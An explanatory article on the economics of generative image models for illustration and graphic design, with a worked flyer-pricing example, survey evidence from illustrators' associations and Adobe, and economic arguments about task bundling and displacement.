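# Generative image models and the economics of illustration, flyer design and commercial graphic work

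## How commercial graphic work is made and paid for

Commercial graphic work is the pictures, page designs and screen designs that businesses and other organisations pay for to sell or announce something or to make themselves recognisable. It includes drawings on greeting cards, flyers in café windows and online checkout pages. A generative image model is a program that produces a new picture from a text prompt, sometimes with reference pictures. These programs reached the general public in 2022, and by 2026 they could produce pictures with readable text and finished-looking layouts. How much paid work they replace depends partly on what clients buy from designers, which is often more than a picture.

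Illustrators sell pictures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Craft and Fine Artists* lists books, magazines, textiles, wrapping paper and calendars among the places where their pictures appear. Illustrators commonly license a picture for a stated use and keep the other rights, so the Graphic Artists Guild's handbook for American illustrators and designers covers licensing agreements as well as freelance rates.

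A graphic designer sells layouts for flyers, posters, logos and social media graphics. A layout is the arrangement and relative size of text, pictures and empty space on a page or screen. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, the US government's task list for the occupation, includes generating new images with software, as well as drawing up sample layouts, talking with clients, researching the audience and preparing files for the printer.

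According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, web and interface designers are responsible for colour, type and layout, and also for whether a page functions, is easy to use and works across browsers and devices. They build and test prototypes. This work pays more than other design work. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of official US data, gives median pay in May 2025 as $104,000 for web and interface designers, $62,960 for graphic designers and $55,490 for fine artists, a category that includes illustrators.

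Those medians cover only employees, because the official wage survey does not collect the earnings of self-employed people. The omission matters little for web and interface designers, 10% of whom were self-employed in 2024. It matters more for graphic designers, 19% of whom were self-employed in 2021, according to official figures in Truity's careers page *Graphic Designer*. The share is 57% among craft and fine artists, the wider group that includes illustrators, so wage statistics are weakest for illustrators.

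Employed designers work for design firms, advertising agencies, printers and publishers, or inside an organisation whose main business is something else. Many universities, for example, run a design office that bills other departments. Freelancers find clients by word of mouth or on online marketplaces. Business owners also make a great many flyers themselves, without a designer.

### One flyer, step by step

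For example, the owner of a bakery about to open a second shop might hire a freelancer to design a one-sided flyer and a version of it for social media. The freelancer charges $25 an hour, the average rate for graphic designers on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Upwork estimates that a flyer takes from one hour to more than ten. The illustrative split below totals eight hours because the bakery has no template, finished text or picture.

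| Step | What the designer does | Hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Agrees purpose, audience, size, deadline and budget with the owner | 1 | $25.00 |
| Copy | Cuts the owner's notes down to a headline, an offer, a date and an address | 1 | $25.00 |
| Picture | Finds and adapts a picture, or makes a simple one | 2 | $50.00 |
| Layout | Arranges text and picture on the page | 2 | $50.00 |
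| Brand rules | Matches the bakery's logo, colours, typefaces and tone | ½ | $12.50 |
| Revisions | Makes the changes the owner asks for | 1 | $25.00 |
| Files | Prepares one file for the printer and one for screens | ½ | $12.50 |
| Total | | 8 | $200.00 |

How long a job takes after the brief depends on the brief itself. Upwork warns clients that a vague one adds time through repeated revisions. Late copy (the text of an advertisement, flyer or web page) also adds time, since a longer headline can force a new layout. For that reason, Brown University's *Project Planning and Fees* makes approval of the final copy the first of four review rounds, and design starts only afterwards. The client is usually responsible for errors. Central Michigan University's *Graphic Design* states that the client must proofread and that the design office is not responsible for a wrong date in text the client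 supplied.

The two hours in the table cover only a modest picture. The owner may have photographs, or the designer may buy a stock image, which a library sells to any number of customers. On 99designs, a site for flyer contests, designers put watermarked stock images into their drafts, and the client buys the licence once a draft has won (*The right designer is just a click away*). A new drawing costs more. Tennessee Tech's *Service Pricing* starts custom illustration at $150, three times what the bakery pays for this step.

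The layout then determines what a passer-by reads first. Every piece from a firm must also follow its brand rules, which set the logo, colours, typefaces and tone. Applying them takes half an hour here because a bakery has few, whereas a bank has many and employs people to enforce them.

Revisions can make a quote inaccurate, so designers limit how many they do at the standard rate. Brown University doubles its hourly rate after the fourth round, and Tennessee Tech charges $30 for each proof after the third. Delivering the files is the last step. Printers use cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, and Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, advises setting up a flyer in those colours and exporting it as a print-ready PDF. Screens need a JPG or PNG, a flat image whose text, picture and background cannot be moved or edited separately. An editable design keeps them separate, so the bakery can change the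 date next year without paying for a new flyer. Clients do not always get the editable file. On Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, inspiredesign19's *I will design a modern business flyer for marketing and promotion* includes it only in some packages. 99designs normally hands it over with the copyright, and Central Michigan University does not release it at all.

The eight hours are also spread over weeks. Brown University's *Planning for Typical Web and Print Projects* allows one week for a poster's content, two for design and three to five days for printing. Most of that time must be spent waiting for text, answers and approval.

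By this estimate, the picture accounts for a quarter of the bill. A program that produced only a picture would save the bakery at most $50, while one that also placed the text could also reduce the $75 charged for layout and copy. Whether the bakery gets the saving depends on how the designer charges. OCAD U's *How Much?!* (2021), a pricing guide from a Toronto art and design university, starts with hours multiplied by an hourly rate, plus the cost of fonts and stock photographs, but one of its contributors prefers to price by what the design will earn the client. Faster work lowers an hourly bill but doesn't necessarily lower a price based on value.

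Actual prices vary widely around $200. Contests on 99designs run from US$199 to US$999, and one spa's $299 contest drew 192 entries from 30 designers for a single prize. Tennessee Tech charges only $70 for a one-sided flier, though an hour of copywriting and a custom drawing would bring it to $290. The bakery's eight hours would cost $720 at Brown University's rate of $90 an hour, which the university calls under-market. Missouri State University's *Editorial and Design Charges* puts small brochures and posters at $300 to $450, but the university's *Design Packages* offers departments up to three hours of work on a flier for $40. Upwork's *Flyer Design* has the lowest of these prices, listing fixed-price flyers from $15 to $25 with delivery in one to five days. Twenty dollars pays for 48 minutes at the site's average rate, so a flyer at that price probably involves little more than fitting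 the client's text into one of the designer's existing layouts.

### Doing without a designer

Business owners had cheap alternatives to hiring a designer long before 2022. Stock libraries had sold pictures online for two decades. Word processors came with flyer templates, layouts in which the user replaces the sample text and picture. Canva, a browser-based design program that opened in 2013, offered thousands of templates to people with no training. Even Upwork points readers to Canva and free stock photographs before suggesting that they hire someone, and the print chain FedEx Office lets customers start from a template when they order flyers.

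Templates and stock images did only part of the job. A template supplies a layout but nothing specific to a particular bakery, and a competitor may use the same stock photo of a croissant. The owner still had to write the copy, choose the colours and spend an evening on the work. But the owner paid little or nothing, and designers had to compete with that price for the work of many small businesses.

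### Displacement, crowd-out and market expansion

Clients could already make cheap flyers with tools like Canva, so the number of AI-made flyers does not show how much work designers lost. Work is displaced when a client would have paid a person for it but uses a tool instead. A bakery that cancels a $200 commission and uses an image model has displaced a designer's work, but a bakery that would otherwise have used Canva has not, even though the flyers look the same.

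Crowd-out is a fall in human-made output or sales caused by competing AI-made output. It can happen even if no client cancels an order. For example, an illustrator who sells ready-made pictures through a stock library may sell fewer after AI-made ones fill the search results. Market expansion is growth in total use or sales because a product becomes cheaper or easier to get.

All of these can occur at once. Suppose the businesses of one town put out 100 flyers a year, 40 from paid designers and 60 from templates. Image models arrive, nothing else changes, and the next year there are 180 flyers, 30 of them from paid designers. Designers have lost ten commissions, a quarter of their flyer work, even though the number of flyers grew by 80%.

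Expansion can also help the people already in the trade. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), a study of art commissions, found that established artists completed more orders and earned more after image models spread, and that newcomers using the models had not taken their share. The paper's explanation is that commissions go back and forth between buyer and artist, and the models of the time could not make small changes on request, like those in the revisions step of the bakery's flyer. Newer models accept such requests, so the finding may not apply to them.

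### Measuring an effect

To say that image models caused a loss, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without them. The usual method in this field is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Here is an invented case, with monthly job postings on a freelance site:

| | Before image models | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
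| Flyer design | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Bookkeeping | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |

Monthly flyer postings fell by 300, but bookkeeping postings, which image models do not affect, fell by 100 over the same period, perhaps because business was slow everywhere. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives an estimated effect of 200 lost flyer postings a month. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) describes the basic estimate as four averages and the differences between them.

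The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that flyer design would have followed the same trend as bookkeeping if image models had never appeared. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes the best-known example of the method, a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, so they compared fast-food employment in the two states before and after. They used Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase. Researchers often argue about the parallel trends assumption because nobody can observe that outcome.

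With AI, it is hard to find an unaffected comparison group like Pennsylvania. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the marketplace Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave an AI tool for writing cover letters to workers on some membership plans and not to others. This allowed a natural comparison, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, which also writes cover letters, a month earlier, so they had to assume that its effect had settled by then. The bookkeeping example has the same weakness. If chatbots were taking bookkeeping work at the time, AI caused part of the 100 lost postings, and 200 understates its total effect on flyer design. If flyer postings had already been falling faster than the rest for some other reason, 200 overstates it.

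The example also counts postings, as much of the research does, and not every posting leads to a hire. On Freelancer.com a client describes the job and sets a minimum budget. Freelancers bid, the site ranks the bids, and the client may talk to a few bidders before choosing one or none. Cui and colleagues counted 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months of 2023, and 282,789 bidders who won 0.11 jobs each on average. That comes to about 31,000 awards, or a little over a quarter of the jobs posted. The share may differ for design, but there is no reason to expect every design posting to end in a payment.

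The number of job postings can also change without a similar change in hires. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI help with writing job posts led to more posts but no more matches. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) describes "ghost jobs" on ordinary job boards, which are advertisements the employer does not intend to fill, and notes that an additional advertisement costs an employer almost nothing. Counts can also understate hiring. A client who liked the winner of a 99designs contest can hire that designer directly for the next flyer, and a count of contests would miss that job.

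## The view that generative tools take paid work from designers and illustrators

Many illustrators and freelance designers believe that image models already take paid work from them, and their trade associations agree. In a joint statement with the Association of Illustrators (AOI) and two other visual artists' organisations, the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, blamed falling commissions and pay on "the competition of AI-generated content in the marketplace".

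On this view, generative tools can take work from designers and illustrators without drawing better than they do, because clients often need only an adequate picture and a tool now supplies one for almost nothing. The illustrator Cedric Hohnstadt writes in *Is AI Killing Illustration?* that clients who have low budgets or are content with average art will use AI because it is "fast, easy, and free".

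In the bakery example, a designer can lose money to a generated picture even when the designer's picture is better. The picture accounted for $50 of the bill. Suppose the owner expects a designer's picture to bring in $70 of extra business and a generated one to bring in $40. The owner would come out $20 ahead after paying the designer, but $40 ahead with the free picture. To keep the job, the designer would have to charge less than $30, the difference in value between the two pictures. The designer therefore loses either the commission or at least 40% of the fee. If a newer model's picture is worth $60 to the owner, the designer would have to charge less than $10.

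A recognisable style should help set an illustrator's work apart, but image models can imitate styles too. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, the children's illustrator Chris Haughton used the image model Midjourney to make a squirrel in Haughton's own style. One of Haughton's book covers appeared 88 times in a single training dataset. A publisher that wants Haughton's name on a book still has to hire Haughton, so the imitation matters most for clients who want only the style.

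The associations also object that AI companies trained these models on illustrators' work without permission. In Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the AOI's chief executive, Rachel Hill, says creators must now compete with "systems built on their own intellectual property". Permission is a separate issue from displacement, because a model trained entirely on licensed pictures could also undercut an illustrator, unless the licences made it expensive to use.

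### The Association of Illustrators' surveys

The Association of Illustrators has surveyed illustrators about AI twice. It ran one of these surveys, the *AI and Copyright Consultation Survey for Illustrators*, in early 2025 to inform its reply to a British government consultation, and non-members could take part. About 32% of respondents said they had lost work to AI. Those who had estimated their losses at £9,262 each on average, according to the SmarterArticles blog article *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026).

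The Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was a ten-minute questionnaire for illustrators across the UK, with 549 respondents. The association concluded that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out", according to The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. The Beijing News reported in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) that nearly half of respondents had lost work opportunities because of AI.

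| What respondents reported in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Lost work because a client chose generative AI | 46% |
| Received AI-made images in a brief or mood board | 62% |
| Received a request to copy, alter or redraw an AI-made image | 36% |
| Came under pressure to accept a lower fee | 31% |
| Received a request for faster delivery | 27% |

More than half of the respondents also said their income from illustration had fallen over the past 12 months, 22% of them by more than half.

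The 46% includes anyone who has lost a job this way, whether it was a small drawing or a client's whole account. Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median loss in that group was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, far less than the 2025 average of £9,262, which a few very large losses may have pulled up. Even the median loss is a lot of money for visual artists in the UK, who earn a median of £17,500 a year, even with several jobs, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities*.

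These percentages probably overstate how common the losses are, because the respondents were not a random sample. The AOI published an open link and asked people to pass it on to illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. In the invitation, it mentioned reduced fees and shorter deadlines, and said the answers would support campaigning. It also asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to complete the ten-minute survey.

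An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 5,000 illustrators saw the link and 1,000 of them had lost work to AI. If a quarter of those 1,000 replied, along with 7.5% of the other 4,000, the AOI would have 550 responses, and 45% of them would report lost work, compared with a true share of 20%. The real response rates can't be checked because nobody knows how many people saw the link. Even a survey by an organisation with a known membership can get few replies. When the Society of Authors surveyed writers, translators and illustrators in January 2024, it had 12,500 members and received 787 responses, SmarterArticles reports. Among the illustrators who replied, 26% had lost work.

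Surveys of illustrators probably also miss some lost work, because people who have given up illustration are unlikely to fill them in. The design magazine Creative Boom quotes a former illustrator, Tom Parsons, who got tired of clients who stopped replying and became an art teacher.

The rise in the share of respondents who had lost work to AI, from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026, is better evidence than either figure alone, because a bias that was equally strong in both years would not produce a rise. But the 2025 invitation was about copyright and the 2026 one opened with changes to illustrators' work, so they may have attracted different people. The overall figure also depends on the make-up of the sample. In 2026, 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, against 36% of the rest. An overall figure of 46% means that about 42% of the sample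 considered themselves part of a marginalised group. If 20% had, the overall figure would have been 41%.

### How an illustrator knows why work was lost

Clients who decide against hiring an illustrator rarely explain why. One freelancer told Creative Boom that people used to message him constantly about album covers, merchandise and beer labels, but that the past year had been "a ghost town". The bands and breweries may have used an image model, hired somebody cheaper or spent nothing. Illustrators could therefore blame AI wrongly, or lose jobs to it without ever learning that the jobs existed.

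Several people can also report the same lost job. If the spa that ran the 99designs contest had instead talked to all 30 designers and then used an image model, each could truthfully say that a client had chosen AI over them, although only one paid job had disappeared.

The figures on changed briefs are more reliable, because respondents have seen the AI-made pictures that clients sent them. About 200 of the 549 respondents had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. These requests show that some clients now produce a first version themselves, but they don't prove displacement, since the client is still talking to an illustrator and may pay well. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) notes that comics artists in the survey had lost jobs to AI and also taken jobs redrawing its output.

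The same change can happen inside a salaried job. SmarterArticles describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian who joined a publisher as an illustrator and ended up writing prompts and tidying the results. She resigned after her Instagram post about it drew around seven million views and brought her new commissions. A survey limited to lost jobs would not have counted her.

Losing work to AI doesn't always mean earning less. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey of about 600 members of the Association of Photographers. Although 58% said they had lost work to AI, respondents' income had risen 10% in a year. Their commissions had fallen, so perhaps the remaining jobs paid better, or photographers found other work.

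### Lower fees for people who keep their clients

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) describes how AI could lower fees even when the client still hires a person. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. All had active profiles on platforms such as Upwork or Fiverr and had earned more than $300, and 25 were students. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used generative AI in their own work, seven said it was replacing work, and six reported both.

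Mostafizur Rahman, a freelance graphic designer and video editor, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most, and that many people are losing their jobs because of it. The 15 minutes covers making the logo, but agreeing on what the client wants and revising the result may take as long as before.

Faster work can lower prices because competitors can afford to charge less and clients learn that the work has become easy. Sajjad Hossain, who moved from graphic design to academic writing, said freelancers in his community once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charge one to three. He mostly blamed inexperienced newcomers, followed by template sites such as Canva and by AI.

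Israt Jahan, who does social media marketing, says that when she asks clients why they offer less than she quoted, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can get the discount without using an image model, as in the bakery example, where the owner's free alternative limits the designer's price to $30.

Hasan calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the market price of the work falls. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, a company that sells design templates and stock material. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial gain. More than half did not tell their clients they used it, perhaps because a client who knows a job took minutes may ask for a discount.

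The interviews show how fees could fall, but not how often they do. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and only one of them worked in design and media. None said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan found the participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and heard about clients only from the freelancers. Participants also had to have an active profile, which excluded anyone who had quit, so the sample may understate the harm.

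### Which commissions went first

Working illustrators mostly agree on which jobs went first. Hohnstadt lists event flyers, and budget logos and mascots for small businesses. The freelancer in Creative Boom missed the enquiries they used to get about album covers, merchandise and beer labels. Three of the people Hasan interviewed expected AI to replace basic tasks such as banners and simple logos. Most of these are small, one-off jobs, so clients often need only an adequate picture.

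AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, based on conversations with illustration agents and artists at the end of 2025, reports that some illustrators at the other end of the market thrived that year, as did their agencies. Agents have a reason to sound confident, and they mostly represent established illustrators. But the adequate-picture argument predicts this pattern, because clients who care a great deal about the difference between two pictures will keep paying for the better one.

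Cheap commissions also used to give beginners their first clients and published work. Hohnstadt therefore expects new illustrators to suffer most, as more of them compete for the few beginner-level clients who object to AI or don't know how to use it. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer Hasan interviewed, said junior positions had already disappeared and one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people.

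That is one person's impression, and freelancers may find it easier to believe that AI threatens other people. In Hasan's study, 11 of the 16 people who said AI was replacing work thought it was happening mainly to others, such as beginners or people in other sectors. The AOI survey, however, found effects in many fields of illustration, including comics.

### Other reasons for weak demand

Illustrators had trouble with money before image models existed. In Design Week's *Illustrators’ Survey 2019/2020 reveals continued financial struggle of profession*, one in three illustrators said clients often asked them to work for free, and 54% did not feel confident negotiating fees. Some fees have been falling for a long time. One contributor to Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* remembers book covers paying around £450 fifteen years ago and is now offered £350 for some.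 Image models have been available to the public for only a small part of that period.

The watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie says in the same article that publications have closed and that digital magazines have moved to quick social media content, which doesn't suit her style. Illustrators told the magazine It's Nice That in 2024 that creative budgets were shrinking, that magazines were commissioning fewer covers, and that clients had become more willing to accept newer artists' lower rates. According to 新京报, the AOI likewise warns in the report on its own results against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, because they also face a weak economy and years of cuts to creative budgets.

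Surveys of illustrators cannot separate these causes, because the same person may lose a magazine column to a closure and a book cover to an image model in one year. People who think AI is taking work reply that the fall also appears in platform records, which don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Hasan cites studies in which postings for image creation on a large freelance platform fell by 17% after image generators arrived, and freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both jobs and earnings. Stock-image sales and national job counts provide further checks. The platform results apply most directly to small jobs for one-off clients, since illustrators who get book commissions through an agent may never appear in those records.

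## The view that the tools change designers' tasks but keep designers employed

Economists who study automation and companies that sell design software are often more hopeful than the illustrators' associations. They accept that a tool can now make an adequate picture for almost nothing, but they argue that a client who commissions a flyer buys a bundle of tasks. As the economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, "labour markets price jobs, not tasks". When one task becomes cheap, the client still needs somebody to choose between options, direct the work, deal with everyone who has to approve it, and answer for the result.

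A stronger version of the view is that the remaining tasks also gain value. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans quotes the remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and points out that the job could instead shrink, with fewer people doing it.

### The bakery's flyer with the picture and layout removed

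The designer of the bakery's flyer spent two of the eight hours on the picture and two on the layout. If an image model now makes the picture, the designer still has to write a prompt, reject pictures with misshapen croissants and pick one that leaves room for the headline, which might take half an hour. If the tool also makes the first layout, the designer might need another half-hour to check and correct it.

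| Hours spent on | No AI | AI makes the picture | AI makes the picture and first layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layout | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Choosing and correcting | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Brand rules | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Revisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Files | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Total | 8 | 6½ | 5 |
| Price at $25 an hour | $200.00 | $162.50 | $125.00 |

The tool removes four hours of work but adds an hour of checking its output, so the job falls from eight hours to five. Three of those five hours go on the brief, the copy and the revisions, which consist largely of finding out what the owner wants. Those steps used to be 37.5% of the job and are now 60%. Even if checking took no time, the bakery would still pay for four hours.

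The designer still earns $75 less from the flyer. A designer who kept charging $200 would earn $40 an hour, but only if the owner didn't ask for a discount and no competitor offered one.

The table's figures also hold only if the designer operates the tool. If the owner generates the picture and layout at home and wants only a print-ready file, the designer gets half an hour's work and earns $12.50.

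### When clients can split a job

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) study this difference in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* with a model of a job that has two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, splitting the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if lower prices don't bring in enough extra customers. In a strong bundle, splitting the tasks costs too much, so the worker uses AI within the job and keeps a share of what the client pays for the whole.

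In the Silicon Continent essay, Garicano lists three traits that make a bundle of tasks stronger. The first is unpredictable demand. The bakery's owner may ask for a flyer and realise halfway through that customers also need a map. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a designer who has talked to the owner picks a more suitable picture. The third is responsibility. Clients and regulators want somebody to blame if work that AI drafted and a person signed off goes wrong.

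Designers' responsibility for their work probably protects their jobs more at a bank than at a bakery. Clients are usually responsible for errors in the text anyway, so a bakery owner would lose little protection against such errors by switching to an image model. Some clients are already splitting jobs by making a first version with AI and asking an illustrator to redraw it.

Garicano's example of travel agents shows that an occupation can survive while most of its workers leave. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment of American travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved towards luxury trips and charged planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. If design went the same way, there would be far fewer designers, but those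 who stayed would earn more relative to other workers.

### How the remaining tasks could gain value

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. They borrow the economist Michael Kremer's idea that when every step has to go right, one bad step spoils the whole product, as a wrong date spoils a flyer with a beautiful picture. Kremer named the idea after the O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

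In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who divides h hours evenly among n tasks. Each task reaches a quality of ah/n, where a is the worker's productivity, and output is the product of these qualities, (ah/n)ⁿ. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend more time on each of the others, and output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a flyer consists of four tasks of two hours each, and a is 1, so each task's quality equals the hours spent on it. The flyer scores 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine makes the picture at a quality of 1.5, the designer can spend 2⅔ hours on each of the other three tasks. The score rises to 1.5 × 2⅔ × 2⅔ × 2⅔, or about 28, even though the picture is worse.

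That result depends on the designer still spending eight hours on the flyer and the client being willing to pay for all eight. A company launching a national campaign might pay for the better version, but a bakery owner satisfied with the old quality has more reason to take the five-hour flyer and save $75.

Gans describes an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that pay also depends on which tasks disappear. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and wages can fall while employment rises. Searching for a stock photo is probably a routine part of flyer design, but drawing is an illustrator's main expertise. The argument is therefore less reassuring for illustrators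 than for designers, because an illustrator who only tidies up AI-made pictures can be easier to replace.

A strong bundle of tasks may also protect some workers but not others. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) shows that a top job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. In a design studio, the art director might keep their job while the assistant who made the first drafts loses theirs.

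### Adobe's evidence on how creatives use AI

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026). Adobe sells AI design tools, so it benefits if designers believe they can use AI and keep their jobs. It surveyed 1,433 people in the US and UK in late April 2026, without telling them which company was asking. Only 606 were creative professionals, and the other 827 were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists.

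The survey found that professionals used AI mostly at the beginning and end of a job. Among US professionals, 84.8% felt positive about its effect on brainstorming. Among US photo professionals, 57.6% made substantial use of it to remove distracting backgrounds and 50% to combine images. Far fewer used it in between. Across all disciplines, 24.1% of US professionals used it in reviews with collaborators, and 8.1% of the photo professionals used it to set up cameras and lights.

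Adobe concludes that the work in the middle has expanded, and that creatives now spend more of their effort on selection, direction, client communication and accountability. But it didn't measure changes in how they spend their time, and it acknowledges that its conclusion rests on interviews and a one-off survey. Some of the tasks with low AI use are also physical, such as setting up a camera, which flyer designers don't do.

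Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), published the same month, surveyed nearly 2,000 creatives in the US, UK and Japan. It found creatives using AI in every part of the job, including the parts that the bundle argument leaves to people.

| Task | AI helps at least a little | AI does a substantial amount or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Researching references and styles | 86% | 45% |
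| Brainstorming | 83% | 38% |
| Preparing final work, such as sizes and formats | 74% | 39% |
| Revising after feedback | 67% | 32% |
| Organising files | 65% | 37% |
| Reviewing with collaborators or clients | 56% | 27% |

Designers still use AI least for reviews, as the bundle argument predicts. But if AI can also shorten revisions and file preparation, the bakery's designer will not keep all five hours.

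Some clients allow AI in mock-ups but not in final work, which limits what the tools can replace. One art director told Adobe that her team could storyboard an advertisement with AI but could not use it to generate people in the final version. Another said her company allowed AI in final work only if the models were ethically trained and did not infringe copyright. Under rules like these, AI speeds up the early stages, but a person still has to make the picture that customers see. The interviews can't show how many clients have such rules.

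The study also contains evidence against Adobe's conclusion. Several respondents were making fewer social media graphics because some clients now generated their own, and Adobe describes a growing tolerance for "AI mid" work, which is acceptable but not excellent. Adobe had no commercial reason to exaggerate this displacement. The study doesn't give the number of clients or the value of the lost work, but it reports that 46.2% of US professionals saw AI as a threat to their profession.

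### The 8% rise in job postings

Adobe's headline figure is an 8% rise in US job postings for creative professionals, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to about 11,300 in April 2026. However, the two counts came from different sources. Adobe based the first on job advertisements on Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Because Indeed then changed its policy, Adobe based the second on postings collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company.

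The counts differ by 800 postings. If Revelio's data covered 8% more of the job market than the three websites did, the count would have risen by 8% with no change in vacancies. If it covered less than the websites did, the true rise would be larger than 8%. Adobe could have checked this by counting one month in both sources, but it reports no such count. The larger samples from which it picked out the creative professional jobs shrank from about 28,000 postings to about 25,000.

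The comparison is also between September and April, so seasonal hiring could explain some of the change. Adobe acknowledges that job postings are not hires. Mckeon (2026), in *Why demand for designers is on the rise*, reports that a Figma survey of design managers also found that hiring was up, but Figma, like Adobe, sells design software.

However, government data compiled by Adobe show that the number of employed graphic designers fell 7.7%, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 a year later. Their median wage rose 2.7%, roughly in line with inflation. The data exclude the self-employed and end four months before Adobe's first count of job postings, so hiring could have recovered since.

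Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* uses one data provider throughout, which avoids the change of source. It covers nearly 180 million job postings worldwide, all from company websites, between January 2023 and October 2025. Total postings fell by 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Postings for computer graphic artists fell by 33% and for photographers by 28%, while those for graphic designers stayed much closer to the overall trend. Bloomberry attributes this difference to graphic designers spending much of their time interpreting clients' feedback, which fits the bundle argument.

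But the category of computer graphic artists includes 3D and visual effects artists, so trouble in film or games could have caused some of that fall. Postings for corporate compliance specialists also fell by 29%, which Bloomberry attributes to weaker enforcement of regulations, not AI. A large fall alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

### Fewer hours per flyer

The main objection to this view is that if each flyer takes fewer hours, clients need fewer designers unless they order more flyers. In the town whose businesses commissioned 40 flyers a year, designers spent eight hours on each, or 320 hours in total. At five hours each, the same 40 flyers would take 200 hours. To keep the designers equally busy, businesses would have to commission 64 flyers, 60% more.

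Those 64 flyers at $125 would cost $8,000, the same as 40 at $200. At the same hourly rate, designers keep their hours only if clients' total spending on them doesn't fall. Imas makes the same point in terms of elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Employment grows if sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls, and shrinks otherwise.

People who hold this view reply that demand for graphics is growing fast enough to offset the time AI saves. Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026) describes a March survey of more than 800 US marketers and creatives, in which the creatives estimated that AI saved them an average of 17 hours a week. If designers now do 57 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, employers need 43% more work to keep them all busy. In the survey, 83% of marketers said demand for content had at least doubled in two years.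 Among creatives, 46% thought job opportunities had increased over the past year and 30% thought they had declined.

A doubling would be more than enough if all the extra work went to designers. But marketers can meet some of the demand themselves, and 68% of the creatives worried that other teams would try to make graphics without them. Nearly a third also said AI let them work fewer hours, so not all the time saved went into extra output.

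Designers could also fill their hours with larger commissions instead of more of them. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that AI-related job posts on Upwork list slightly more tasks and have larger budgets than other posts.

Desktop publishing is the best historical example for this view. BU Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) describes how James Bessen, now an economist, developed software in the 1980s that showed users a page as it would look in print. Demand for typesetting fell dramatically, but the need for graphic designers grew. The new work did not necessarily go to typesetters. Employment has since fallen even among desktop publishers, who format pages with such software. The US had 4,000 of them in May 2024 and 3,350 a year later, according to Adobe's compilation, although a change in such a small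 occupation is hard to measure.

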